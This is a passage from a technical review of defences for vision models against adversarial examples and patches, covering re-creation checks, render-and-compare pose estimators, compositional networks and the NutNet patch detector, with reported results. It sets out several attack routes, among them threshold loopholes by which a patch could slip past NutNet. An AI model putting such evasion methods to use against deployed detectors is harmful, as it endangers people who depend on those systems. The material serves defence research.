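The search could try two untested strategies. The first is to choose a false label that hardly changes the edges, as may happen when "building" replaces "person" for someone in dark clothes in front of a dark building. The second is to look for unusual label maps. An image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 524,288 labels, and some odd mixture of "pole", "wall" and "traffic sign" might make the generator draw something like a person without using the "person" label. The generator learned from correct label maps, so its training does not rule this out.

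An attacker can also keep the label map plausible. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a network to produce perturbations that change chosen labels and preserve the others. One of their attacks, "vanishing into the context", makes objects blend into their surroundings in the label map. They did not aim it at a re-creation defence, but it produces the kind of local change that the HOG check misses.

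*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that defences for segmentation often work against only one type of attack.

### What a list of boxes leaves open

A box detector gives a generator far less information. Ten detected objects provide ten labels and forty box coordinates, compared with half a million pixel labels in a Cityscapes image. The boxes do not specify the objects' outlines or poses, or describe the road, the buildings or the sky.

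*Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (Cao and Johnson, 2021) investigates what detectors respond to by generating images from their outputs. Its method, layout inversion, starts from a list of boxes and labels and adjusts an image's pixels to make the detector return that list. Steps such as non-maximum suppression block the gradient, so the method alternates between two updates, repeating the pair 1,000 times. It first finds the smallest change to the detector's raw outputs that would give the desired list, then adjusts the pixels to bring the raw outputs closer to that target.

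The images contain recognisable details, such as the wheels of a bicycle or the ears of a horse, but they also show that boxes leave much of an image undetermined. Cao and Johnson inverted 1,000 COCO layouts with Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, and ran the same detector on the resulting images. They scored the boxes and outlines separately by average precision, from 0 to 100.

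| Information used to generate the image | Score for boxes | Score for outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and labels | 94.3 | 26.8 |
| Boxes, labels and outlines | 93.6 | 85.1 |

In an image re-created from boxes and labels alone, the detector finds nearly every object in the right place, but the outlines rarely match those in the original photograph. A defence that compared the two images would therefore find large differences even when every box and label was correct.

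The images also depend on the detector that produced them. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, scored 91.6 on images generated from its own outputs, while Faster R-CNN scored 59.4 on the same images. This suggests that RetinaNet recognises objects partly by features specific to RetinaNet.

Layout inversion is unsuitable as a defence because it follows the detector's gradients to an image that produces the required output, much as an attack does. If an attack has made the detector report an umbrella, the inversion produces an image in which the detector finds an umbrella, and this image may include patterns that mean nothing to a person. A defence needs a generator trained separately on real photographs, as in the work of Lis and colleagues.

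### Unexplained pixels after a hiding attack

With a generator that works from boxes, appearing and miscategorisation attacks would be easier to detect than other attacks, because the defence could compare the original and re-created images inside each reported box. The comparison would have to tolerate differences in pose and colour, perhaps by using a discrepancy network trained on boxes with wrong labels. The classes would also have to be fine enough. Cityscapes has one class for all traffic signs, so a defence whose generator was trained on its labels could not detect a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign.

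Hiding attacks are harder to detect this way because an object detector does not label the background. When a segmentation network misses a pedestrian, it assigns those pixels another label, such as "road", and the generator can render road there. A box detector only leaves the area without a box, which is consistent with a tree, a shop window or a shadow being there.

Layout inversion has the same gap. Cao and Johnson require only that the detector report nothing outside the listed boxes, so the background can contain anything the detector doesn't report. When they dropped this requirement and optimised a single object, unrequested objects also appeared. Broccoli appeared beside a carrot, and people appeared in more than a fifth of the images generated for a bed. A generator that behaves similarly could add objects that are not in the photograph, or by chance draw the object that an attack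 had hidden.

A defence therefore needs to model the background before it can identify unexplained pixels. It could run a segmentation network alongside the detector and re-create the scene from both outputs. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker would then have to suppress its box and also make the segmentation network label it as road or building. This would make the attack harder, but DAG can already target both pixels in segmentation and proposals in detection, so an attacker could try to fool the two networks together.

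The defence would also have to examine small regions, because a score for the whole image misses a single pedestrian. As with SCEME, each additional region adds another chance of a false alarm, and here flaws in the generated background would cause more false alarms. For objects the detector does report, a 3D model of each class could supply some of the shape that a box leaves out.

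## Comparing the image with models of object shape and parts

A robot that picks up objects needs the pose of each one, meaning its position and orientation. One way to find the pose is render-and-compare, which renders a 3D model of the object in a trial pose, compares the result with the sensor data, and adjusts the pose until the two agree. It searches over poses much as ABS searches over latent codes. The comparison can also test the object's label, because if the label is wrong, the model for that label should not fit well in any pose.

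Most researchers who built such systems wanted them to cope with darkness, clutter and objects that partly hide one another. Few of their tests included a deliberate attacker, which may be harder to cope with.

### How depth measurements can overrule a false proposal

Liu, Costantini and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Object Estimation using Generative-Discriminative Inference for Secure Robotics Applications*, tested a method called the SAND filter on a robot whose camera records depth as well as colour. A neural network first gives every candidate box in the colour image a confidence for each of 15 household objects. The SAND filter keeps all the boxes, including the low-confidence ones that an ordinary detector would discard, so a later stage can still find an object that the network nearly missed.

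That later stage looks for each object in four steps:

1. It places many trial poses in the scene, with more of them inside boxes that have high confidence.
2. For each pose, it renders the object's 3D model as a cloud of points and counts how many match points measured by the depth camera.
3. It combines this match with the network's confidence to score the pose.
4. It copies the poses with high scores, drops those with low scores, shifts the copies slightly at random, and returns to the second step.

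Some of the same researchers refined the design in GRIP, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *GRIP*, describe in more detail. GRIP scores a pose by

W = 0.1 c + 0.1 I_box + 0.3 I_all + 0.25 I_edge + 0.25 I_flat

where c is the network's confidence in the box. Each I is the share of rendered points that lie within 5 mm of a measured point. I_all uses the whole model, I_box only the part inside the proposed box, and I_edge and I_flat only sharp edges and flat surfaces.

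Suppose the robot is looking for a can. The network gives a confidence of 0.9 to a box that contains a mug and only 0.2 to the box with the can. If 30% of the rendered points match at the mug and 90% at the can, on all four measures, the mug scores 0.36 and the can 0.83, so GRIP picks the box with the can. Even if the network gave the wrong box a confidence of 1 and the right box 0, this would add only 0.1 to the wrong box's score. Chen and colleagues kept the network's influence small because its proposals were often inaccurate.

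An attacker who alters the colour image does not change the depth measurements, so the attack affects the proposals but not most of the comparison. GRIP also searches for every object it knows, instead of checking only those a detector reports, so it can find an object that the attacker has hidden from the detector.

An attacker could still exploit the way GRIP chooses where to start its trial poses. GRIP uses 625 of them, so a box with 0.1% of the total confidence would receive fewer than one on average. An attack that pushed confidence at the true location close to zero might leave no trial poses there. The random shifts, initially about 7 cm, would help only if another trial pose started nearby.

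The method also needs an exact 3D model of each object, and GRIP assumes that the scene contains at most one of each. These conditions are easier to meet on a kitchen table than on a street.

### Results in darkness and clutter

The "adversarial environments" in the GRIP paper's full title are dark or cluttered scenes, not scenes optimised to fool the system. Chen and colleagues arranged objects on a table in 40 ways and photographed each arrangement in normal light, in darkness, under single lamps and with the objects piled up.

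They compared GRIP with a method in which PoseCNN, a neural network, estimates the pose directly and a standard step then aligns the object model with the depth data. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how often the estimated pose falls within error limits of up to 4 cm.

| System | Normal scenes | Varied lighting | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseCNN with alignment | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
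| GRIP | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

GRIP is more accurate than PoseCNN in all three settings, but the results do not show that it is more robust to worse conditions. Varied lighting lowers GRIP's score by 13%, compared with 4% for PoseCNN, and clutter lowers both scores by 17 to 18%.

GRIP did worse than PoseCNN on several objects with thin parts or handles, such as scissors and mugs, which give the depth camera few points to measure. It also confused two clamps that differ only in size. Comparing shapes cannot distinguish objects that differ only in what is printed on them, such as two round traffic signs.

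Liu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the second stage can correct the first. When both methods used VGG16, the SAND filter's proposals had an mAP of 0.296, compared with 0.926 for Faster R-CNN. Yet the SAND filter placed 75.8% of objects within 10 cm of their true pose, while Faster R-CNN followed by a simple alignment step placed 70.2%. The SAND filter did better with eight of the ten networks they tried. Some of this gain may come from its more thorough pose search rather than from correcting false proposals.

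Liu and colleagues also asked a robot to pick up a Coke can in a normal scene, in the dark, with another object partly covering the can, and with a brown wrapper on the can. Faster R-CNN found the can only in the normal scene. With the SAND filter, the robot picked it up every time. They tested one scene of each kind and left deliberate attacks to future work.

### Rendering features in place of surfaces

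Many detectors have no depth camera, and a car detector must recognise car models it has never seen. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) therefore renders learned features instead of surfaces or colours. It represents a class of objects by a 3D mesh with about 1,200 corner points. Each point stores a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what a neural network usually computes for that part of the object. For example, a point on the front wheel of the car mesh stores typical features of a front wheel.

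NeMo renders the mesh in a trial pose to produce a feature map, and compares it with the map that a ResNet50 network computes from the photograph. It then adjusts the pose by gradient descent to reduce the difference. In the simplified form that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Category-Level 6D Pose Estimation with Coarse-to-Fine Rendering of Neural Features*, give for this loss, NeMo minimises

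L(m) = ½ Σ_object ‖f_i − C_i(m)‖² + ½ Σ_background ‖f_i − b‖²

Here m is the pose and f_i is the feature vector from the photograph at position i. C_i(m) is the rendered mesh's feature vector at that position, and b is a typical background vector. The first sum covers the positions inside the rendered mesh, and the second covers the rest.

If a lamp post stands in front of a car, the photograph's features at the post will not match the car in any pose. NeMo therefore lets the background model explain any position inside the mesh that the object model explains badly. If it considers both explanations equally likely beforehand, the first sum becomes

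½ Σ_object min( ‖f_i − C_i(m)‖², ‖f_i − b‖² )

If the squared distance at one position is 9 from the expected car door and 4 from the background, NeMo uses the smaller value, 4, and marks the position as hidden. The post then has less influence on the pose, and the visible parts of the car determine it.

Gradient descent works only if the loss has few false minima. During training, NeMo therefore makes the features of different parts of an object as distinct as possible from one another and from the background. For example, the features of a car's front wheel should differ from those of its rear wheel. At test time, NeMo tries 144 poses and starts gradient descent from the one with the lowest loss. This takes about eight seconds per image on one graphics processor.

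Wang and colleagues tested NeMo on PASCAL3D+, a dataset of vehicles, furniture and other rigid objects, and on a version of the dataset in which other objects were pasted over the originals. The table gives the share of images in which the estimated orientation was within 30 degrees of the truth, grouped by how much of the object was hidden. StarMap finds key points on the object, and the ResNet50 classifier chooses directly from a list of orientations. This version of NeMo uses simple boxes as meshes.

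| Method | Nothing hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMap | 89.4% | 71.1% | 47.2% | 22.9% |
| ResNet50 classifier | 87.6% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| NeMo | 86.7% | 77.2% | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| NeMo without the background option | 85.2% | 76.0% | 63.2% | 44.4% |
| NeMo without training for distinct features | 69.7% | 58.0% | 44.6% | 26.9% |

The background option adds only one to three percentage points, while training the features adds 17 to 21. Detailed shape also matters little, as NeMo did slightly worse with detailed meshes than with boxes. Most of NeMo's accuracy therefore depends on the neural network that computes the features, which is also the part an attacker can most easily manipulate.

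These tests are easier than object detection because Wang and colleagues gave NeMo the class, centre and size of each object.

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested NeMo on photographs that differ from the training images in one respect at a time. NeMo estimated the object's orientation correctly in 51.7% of images with unusual object shapes, and a ResNet50 classifier did so in 43.5%. For unusual viewpoints, the figures were 56.9% and 45.2%. But the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other on images with unusual textures, surroundings or weather. A norm-bounded perturbation changes an object's appearance rather than its geometry, so NeMo's 3D model may give little protection against it.

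Zhao and colleagues report two different results for NeMo on partly hidden objects, 62.2% in one place and 50.8% in another, both higher than the ResNet50 classifier's 41.6%. They also found that the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 40.6% to 10.0% when other objects covered parts of the target and its surroundings. Detectors therefore have much to gain from handling occlusion better, even without an attack.

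### Choosing a label and finding objects by rendering

NeMo estimates the pose of an object whose class it already knows. RCNet, which Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare*, introduced, also chooses the class. It fits the mesh of every class to the photograph's features and picks the class with the lowest loss:

(ŷ, m̂) = argmin over y and m of L_y(m)

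Here L_y is the loss for the mesh of class y. As in ABS, the method compares reconstructions across classes, so it can find the correct label as well as reject a wrong one.

Applying this rule directly to NeMo gave poor results, because NeMo trains a separate feature network for each class, so the losses are not comparable between classes. RCNet uses one network for all classes and trains the features of different classes to be distinct. When other objects hid 60 to 80% of the target, RCNet classified 59.1% of PASCAL3D+ images correctly, compared with 45.2% for ResNet50 and 22.3% for NeMo. RCNet and ResNet50 both exceeded 99% on unobstructed objects.

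On an earlier version of the dataset of unusual photographs, RCNet averaged 86.0% accuracy and ResNet50 averaged 57.2%. This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Zhao and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet50 on the extended dataset, and it classified 65 to 76% of images correctly under the same five kinds of change.

Fitting every class is slow, so Jesslen and colleagues added a shortcut. An ordinary network classifies the image first, and the system accepts its label if the confidence exceeds 95%. Otherwise, the system takes the network's three most likely classes and poses, finds the combination with the lowest reconstruction loss, and refines it. If the result still fits badly, the system runs the full search. The shortcut reduces computation by 41% on average.

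The shortcut is safe only if the network rarely gives wrong labels with high confidence. That is true for ordinary photographs, but many attacks produce such labels, which would then bypass the comparison between classes.

RCNet classifies one object per image, whereas a detector must also find the objects. Ma and colleagues' method estimates the position and orientation of objects in a photograph that may contain several. An earlier approach would have been to run Faster R-CNN and fit a mesh in each box, but then no mesh would be fitted to an object that Faster R-CNN missed.

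Ma and colleagues instead use the meshes to make proposals. They combine 108 orientations with 729 positions to get 78,732 trial poses per class, and look for those with a low loss. To save time, they calculate in advance where each mesh point appears in each pose, and search the positions in the image before the other dimensions. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates, and gradient descent refines the remaining poses. Where two meshes overlap, the method compares them at each position in the feature map and treats only one as being in front.

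They compared the mesh proposals with those of Faster R-CNN, using the same refinement for both. With 20–40% of the object hidden, the estimated orientation was within 30 degrees of the true one in 66.6% of cases with mesh proposals and 65.8% with Faster R-CNN proposals. With 60–80% hidden, the figures were 27.4% and 23.5%. Faster R-CNN proposals led to more precise orientations when less of the object was hidden.

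The accuracy gain is small, but a system that searches with its own meshes has no separate proposal network for an attack such as R-AP to suppress. The attacker must instead change the features that the meshes are compared with. The method takes about four seconds per object, which is far too long for a moving car.

### Compositional networks and patch attacks

Compositional networks, or CompNets, are the two-dimensional predecessors of NeMo. They describe an object as an arrangement of parts, without a 3D mesh or any rendering. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested whether CompNets' resistance to occlusion also protects them against adversarial patches.

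A CompNet takes features from the middle of an ordinary network, here VGG16, and replaces the final layers with a probability model. It has a dictionary of typical feature vectors, many of which correspond to parts such as wheels. For each class and each position, it learns how likely each dictionary entry is to appear there:

p(f_i | y) = Σ_k α_i,k,y p(f_i | k)

Here α_i,k,y is the probability of entry k at position i for class y, and p(f_i | k) is high when the observed feature resembles that entry. Each class has several such templates because, for example, a car looks different from the front than from the side.

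A separate occluder model, learned from images without the objects of interest, describes features that could belong to anything. At each position, the CompNet uses whichever model fits the feature better. If a patch covers a car door, the occluder model should fit the patch better, and the CompNet can classify the car from the parts still visible.

Cosgrove and colleagues used two black-box attacks. Texture PatchAttack cuts pieces from a collection of textures made for each class and learns by trial and error where to place them. Sparse-RS randomly changes a patch's position and pixels and keeps the changes that help the attack. Both attacks query the defended classifier, but neither specifically exploits how a CompNet works.

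On PASCAL3D+, one patch covering up to 10% of the image fooled the CompNet in 7.8% of cases with Texture PatchAttack and 18.0% with Sparse-RS. The same attacks fooled an ordinary VGG16 in 91.6% and 99.6% of cases, respectively, and an adversarially trained one in 34.2% and 75.4%. The CompNet's accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, slightly below the ordinary VGG16's 98.8%.

The adversarial training used a weaker attack than those in the test, because training against Texture PatchAttack would have taken too long. A network trained against stronger patches might therefore narrow the gap.

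The CompNet was also more vulnerable to larger or more numerous patches. When Texture PatchAttack divided the same total area among eight patches, its success rate rose from 7.8% to 49.2%. One patch covering half the image succeeded in 71.8% of cases.

The second dataset, GTSRB, contains photographs of German traffic signs, and the patches covered at most 1% of the image. The plain CompNet resisted over half of the attacks, but it classified only 61.7% of clean images correctly, because many speed limit signs differ only in their digits.

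Cosgrove and colleagues raised the accuracy in two ways. They trained individual features to predict the class, so that the dictionary would contain entries for particular digits. They also ran an ordinary network first and used the CompNet only if that network's confidence fell below a threshold.

Success rates in the table count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The last column shows the share of all images classified correctly under attack, so it is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Texture PatchAttack and the second for Sparse-RS.

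| Classifier on GTSRB | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 95.2% | 90.1% / 92.6% | 9% / 7% |
| Adversarially trained VGG16 | 95.5% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 19% / 20% |
| Plain CompNet | 61.7% | 23.7% / 43.9% | 47% / 35% |
| Improved CompNet, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 36.4% / 66.0% | 54% / 29% |
| Improved CompNet, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 64.4% / 75.8% | 33% / 23% |

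The version with nearly normal accuracy loses much of its protection. Against Sparse-RS, it classifies only about three percentage points more images correctly than the adversarially trained network. Its ordinary first stage probably explains much of this, because images that this stage misclassifies with high confidence never reach the CompNet. RCNet's shortcut uses the same 0.95 threshold, so it may have the same weakness.

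A CompNet can also show where it used the occluder model, which often reveals the patch. In one example, an attack placed pictures of wheels on an object, and the CompNet treated them as occluders because they were in the wrong place. But on some traffic signs, the CompNet located the patch and still misclassified the sign as a similar one, because the patch covered the detail that distinguishes the two.

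### Whether resistance to occlusion extends to attacks

An adversarial patch is an occluder, but it can do something that a lamp post rarely does. A lamp post removes evidence for the right answer, while a patch can also supply evidence for a wrong one. The difference follows from how a CompNet adds up its evidence. Because it uses the better of two models at every position, the score of class y is the same constant for every class plus

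Σ_i max( 0, log p(f_i | y) − log p(f_i | occluder) )

A position adds to a class's score only if that class explains the feature there better than the occluder model does. Otherwise it adds nothing, so a hidden part cannot count against the correct class, however strange it looks.

Suppose an object covers 100 positions, and each visible position adds 1 point to the correct class and 0.2 points to a wrong class. If an ordinary object hides 60 positions, the correct class still wins by 40 points to 8. If an attacker instead covers those 60 positions with a patch of features typical of the wrong class, each worth 1 point to that class, the wrong class wins by 68 to 40, although the patch hides no more of the object. A patch covering 45 positions would also be enough for the wrong class to win.

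The false features must also appear where the wrong class's template expects them, as the wheel example shows. This makes the attack hard for methods that place textures by trial and error, but an attacker with the network's weights could calculate which pixels produce the required features. The rise in success with eight patches could come from either effect, because scattered patches can hide more of the important parts and also supply false ones in more places.

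Norm-bounded perturbations pose a different problem because they can slightly alter the features at every position, leaving no hidden region to ignore. CompNets use VGG16 features, as did the version of Deep Bayes that Tramèr and colleagues defeated by matching the features of another image. CompNets take these features from a layer that keeps more spatial detail, which could make an exact match harder, but the attacker needs only enough similarity to change the predicted class.

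NeMo and RCNet use meshes with fixed features that can only move and turn, so an attacker has little control over the reconstruction. In this respect, both models are safer than capsule networks, where an attacker can steer the decoder through the latent code. However, the attacker still controls the image features that the system compares with the reconstruction.

In an adaptive attack on RCNet, the attacker could choose a false class and a pose for its mesh, then change the pixels to lower the loss for that mesh and raise the loss for the correct one. The gradient passes from the loss through the feature network to the pixels, so the attacker does not need to calculate gradients through RCNet's pose search. If the search finds a better pose for the false class, that only helps the attack. It is harder to prevent the correct mesh from fitting well in any pose.

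None of these papers reports a white-box attack on its model, so they do not show that the models resist an attacker who can compute gradients. Cosgrove and colleagues used black-box attacks on image classifiers, and the tests of NeMo, RCNet and the mesh-based proposals used occluded or unusual objects. The results support claims of robustness to occlusion and, for CompNets, to black-box patches.

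The SAND filter and GRIP instead compare shapes with depth measurements, which do not pass through a neural network. To defeat that comparison, an attacker would have to put a similar shape in the scene, disturb the depth camera, or keep the search away from the right place. Testing those three attacks would show how much protection a second sensor provides.

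## Finding adversarial patches by autoencoder error

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NutNet, a defence that looks for adversarial patches without knowing which objects an image contains. An autoencoder rebuilds the image in small blocks. Where the result differs too much from the input, NutNet turns the pixels grey. It then passes the image to an ordinary object detector.

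NutNet reconstructs the image without testing an interpretation of it. Its autoencoder needs no label or box, so it can look for a patch that hides a person even though the detector finds nothing there.

### Training an autoencoder to fail on patches

NutNet divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into 32 rows of 32 blocks, each 13 pixels square. Lin and colleagues chose this size because patches that fool detectors usually measure at least a thirtieth of the image height, or about 14 pixels. A small patch adds little to the reconstruction error of a whole image but can account for most of the error in a single block.

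The autoencoder has three encoder layers, three decoder layers and about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC, an earlier defence that trains a network to outline patches.

Training on clean images alone would not be enough. Lin and colleagues argue that the autoencoder would learn to copy any input, including a patch. They therefore also paste random noise, scaled and stretched into various shapes, onto clean images, and train the autoencoder to turn these altered images into noise. This "destructive training" minimises

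D(x, A(x)) + |μ(A(x̃))| + D(σ²(A(x̃)), 1)

Here x is a clean block, x̃ is a block with noise pasted on, A is the autoencoder and D is a distance. The first term trains the autoencoder to copy clean blocks accurately. The other two push its output for altered blocks towards a mean μ of 0 and a variance σ² of 1. Lin and colleagues print the mean without the absolute value, but minimising that would drive the mean below zero, contrary to their stated aim.

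The training uses no real patches, so NutNet does not depend on examples of particular attacks. Uniform noise worked about as well as Gaussian noise.

### From reconstruction error to a mask

NutNet marks a block as suspicious if its average error exceeds a threshold κ₁. Within suspicious blocks, it masks only the pixels whose own error exceeds a second threshold, κ₂.

For example, a person's bounding box might be 100 pixels wide and 240 high, with a diagonal of 260 pixels. In several of the tests, the patch height is a fifth of the diagonal, so this person's patch would be 52 by 52 pixels, or 1.6% of the image. It might cover five of the 13 pixel columns in one block, all the columns in the next three blocks and eight columns in the fifth block.

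The table uses κ₁ = 0.12 and κ₂ = 0.2, the values that match the main results for YOLOv2. The errors are invented, and they are absolute differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Block | Error at its 169 pixels | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.03 everywhere | 0.03 | Unchanged |
| Leaves | 0.3 at 40 pixels, 0.03 at the rest | 0.09 | Unchanged |
| Inside the patch | 0.4 everywhere | 0.40 | All grey |
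| Left edge of the patch | 0.4 at 65 patch pixels, 0.04 at the rest | 0.18 | Patch pixels grey |

The pixel threshold alone would also paint 40 leaf pixels grey, and the block threshold alone would erase the clean part of the edge block. Lin and colleagues tested each threshold alone and both together on YOLOv3, using a people-hiding patch from Thys and colleagues. The detector's average precision (AP) for people was 83.7% with both thresholds, 76.3% with only the block threshold and 68.7% with only the pixel threshold.

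If the patch covered only two columns of the edge block, the average error would be 0.095 and that strip of the patch would stay visible. This probably matters little for a hiding attack. When Lin and colleagues masked a random half of the patch, the AP of YOLOv2 rose from 21.8% to 72.2%, and masking 90% raised it only to 78.3%.

Appearing attacks are less fragile than hiding attacks. With κ₁ at 0.12, raising κ₂ from 0.2 to 0.3 slightly improved YOLOv2's results on clean images and against the hiding patch, but its AP for detecting a false person rose from 1.4% to 21.2%. A defender who expects both attacks therefore needs a lower κ₂ threshold than one who expects only hiding.

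Lin and colleagues also measured how much of each patch the mask covered after changes such as rotation and scaling. NutNet covered 97%, SAC covered 53%, and Jedi covered 39%. Jedi masks areas with unpredictable pixel values. This measure does not penalise a defence for masking clean pixels, so a defence that masked the whole image would score 100%.

### Results against hiding attacks

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on six detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector SSD, and DETR, which uses a transformer. For most hiding attacks, they used INRIA, a dataset of photographs of people.

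The table gives the AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5, before and after adding NutNet. The cells for patches contain two pairs of scores because Lin and colleagues ran each test with and without changes such as blur and rotation. Their text and table caption conflict on which pair includes these changes. The natural-looking patch comes from a generative network that produces realistic images.

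| Detector | Clean images | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Natural-looking patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 84.7 → 86.8% | 31.0 → 78.0%; 21.8 → 78.6% | 63.7 → 70.8%; 47.6 → 64.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.1 → 95.1% | 20.6 → 83.7%; 34.1 → 82.3% | 47.1 → 78.3%; 44.8 → 74.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 95.5 → 94.8% | 41.7 → 82.9%; 47.3 → 83.4% | 87.7 → 85.1%; 81.0 → 85.0% |
| SSD | 85.5 → 83.6% | 41.2 → 74.3%; 30.8 → 72.5% | Not tested |
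| Faster R-CNN | 96.1 → 95.6% | 75.8 → 84.8%; 75.2 → 84.5% | 78.2 → 87.7%; 73.7 → 74.1% |
| DETR | 85.7 → 92.4% | 76.9 → 82.4%; 76.4 → 81.4% | Not tested |

NutNet restores most of the lost accuracy where the patch was effective. The attacks on Faster R-CNN and DETR were weak even without the defence, so those rows provide less evidence of how well it works.

Lin and colleagues report that the defence lowers performance on clean images by 0.4%. In individual tests, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.7, which occurred with DETR. That gain probably comes from an unusually low baseline, because all four competing defences also raised DETR's score on clean images. Without any defence, DETR even scored higher on images with a small adversarial patch (87.2%) than on clean images.

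Part of the remaining drop in score under attack occurs because the patch covers the person. To measure this, Lin and colleagues replaced Thys and colleagues' patch with a plain grey one of the same size. With a patch height of a fifth of the box's diagonal, YOLOv2 scored 76.2% with NutNet and 79.8% with the grey patch. At two fifths, the scores were 34.4% and 33.4%. NutNet removes the adversarial pattern almost completely, but an attacker can still hide a person by covering enough of the body.

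Filling the masked area with plausible content can recover some of this loss. Using a generative network to do this raised YOLOv2's AP under attack from 75.9% to 80.3%, but reduced the system's speed from 41.0 to 17.7 images per second.

Another patch, designed for YOLOv3, is placed in a corner of the image to hide every object. On COCO, it lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 51.3% to 29.9%, and NutNet raised it to 43.8%. On YOLOv4, NutNet raised mAP only from 42.5% to 44.0%. ObjectSeeker, which runs the detector many times with different parts of the image covered, reached 48.2%, though it often needs several seconds per image.

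NutNet beat all four competing defences in most tests, but some of those defences may have run with unsuitable settings. For example, ObjectSeeker reduced the AP of Faster R-CNN on clean images from 96.1% to 41.1%, an implausibly large drop for a working defence.

### False objects, printed patches and running time

For appearing attacks, Lin and colleagues made one patch that YOLOv2 reports as a stop sign and another that it reports as a person. They placed the patches in 1,000 street images from the KITTI driving dataset. In this test, a high AP means that the detector reliably reports the false object.

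Averaged over all detectors, NutNet lowered this score from 80.1% to 2.0%, and its worst result was 8.1%. SAC and ObjectSeeker had almost no effect. Both patches were computed against YOLOv2, so the tests on the other five detectors show only how well NutNet stops transferred attacks.

Lin and colleagues also printed patches 40 or 50 cm across and filmed them while the camera or the object moved. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack succeeded.

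| Printed patch | Without NutNet | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a person (Thys and colleagues) | 83.0% | 0.7% |
| Hides a person, natural-looking | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Hides all objects | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| Appears as a stop sign | 96.3% | 0% |
| Appears as a person | 98.7% | 5.6% |

Each video lasted a little over 40 seconds, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these rates are based on few independent situations. In a separate set of 873 photographs of printed patches in public places, NutNet failed mainly in poor light. Lin and colleagues show examples from this set but give no success rate.

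NutNet adds about 8% to the detector's running time, while SAC roughly halves the detector's speed. NutNet's low overhead makes it far faster than ABS or render-and-compare, and practical for video.

### The adaptive attack on NutNet

Lin and colleagues argue that a very small autoencoder is hard to attack because it can produce so few patterns. They compare it to a network that has only learned to draw cats, which will not draw a car however an attacker alters its input. But the attacker also chooses the patch, so they can look for a harmful pattern that the autoencoder already reproduces well instead of trying to make it produce an unusual one.

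Their adaptive attack does this by minimising L + αE, the attack loss plus the weighted reconstruction error from the first section. The table gives the AP for people without NutNet, then with it.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0% / 78.0% | 20.6% / 83.7% | 41.7% / 82.9% |
| Adaptive, α below 1 | 52.0% / 78.6% | 42.9% / 76.9% | 45.6% / 85.2% |
| Adaptive, α above 1 | 78.0% / 79.6% | 63.0% / 80.5% | 66.0% / 84.9% |

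A large α lets more of the patch escape NutNet's mask but makes the patch worse at hiding people. When α is small, the patch still works on the undefended detector, but NutNet masks it. The attacker's largest gain over the ordinary patch was about seven percentage points, on YOLOv3.

To explain this, Lin and colleagues compared the gradients of L and E during the attack. The two pointed in conflicting directions throughout, so reducing one loss tended to increase the other. However, this does not show that no patch can achieve both aims. At a minimum of L + αE, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the gradient of the sum is zero:

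∇L = −α∇E

The gradients must then point in exactly opposite directions, whether or not the attack has succeeded, so conflict between them near the end of the search is normal for this kind of attack.

The attack also works harder than necessary, because it keeps lowering errors that are already below the thresholds. If the block error is an average of absolute differences, an attacker could aim for either of two loopholes:

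- With an error of 0.19 at every pixel, each block exceeds κ₁ = 0.12, but no pixel exceeds κ₂ = 0.2, so the mask stays empty.
- A block can contain 20 pixels with the maximum error of 1 and still pass, provided the autoencoder copies the other 149 exactly, because its average is only 0.118.

Lin and colleagues tested neither strategy, and both may be hard to carry out. They also did not try alternating gradient steps, which Qin and colleagues found stronger than a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues ran adaptive tests only with hiding attacks, in digital images, on three YOLO detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later found NutNet more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than a defence based on a diffusion model.

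Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, argue that any single fixed threshold makes a patch detector brittle, since an attacker can make the image look normal at that value. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the object detector's early features, without reconstructing anything, and a small network detects patches from how the pattern of strong responses changes across the thresholds.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version of SpaNN without real patches, as NutNet is trained, by replacing the features of attacked images with random numbers. With 20 thresholds and one patch per object, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 96.2% on INRIA, but from 95.7% to 84.2% on the more varied PASCAL VOC images. Most of NutNet's tests against hiding attacks also used INRIA, so its noise training may work less well on other images than it did in those tests.

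### When the autoencoder rebuilds the patch

A test based on reconstruction error fails if the autoencoder reconstructs the patch too well. Destructive training is meant to prevent this, but it uses only noise as a substitute for patches. Small blocks increase the risk, because a 13-by-13-pixel block of a patch, like one of a painted wall, may contain only an edge or a smooth change of colour.

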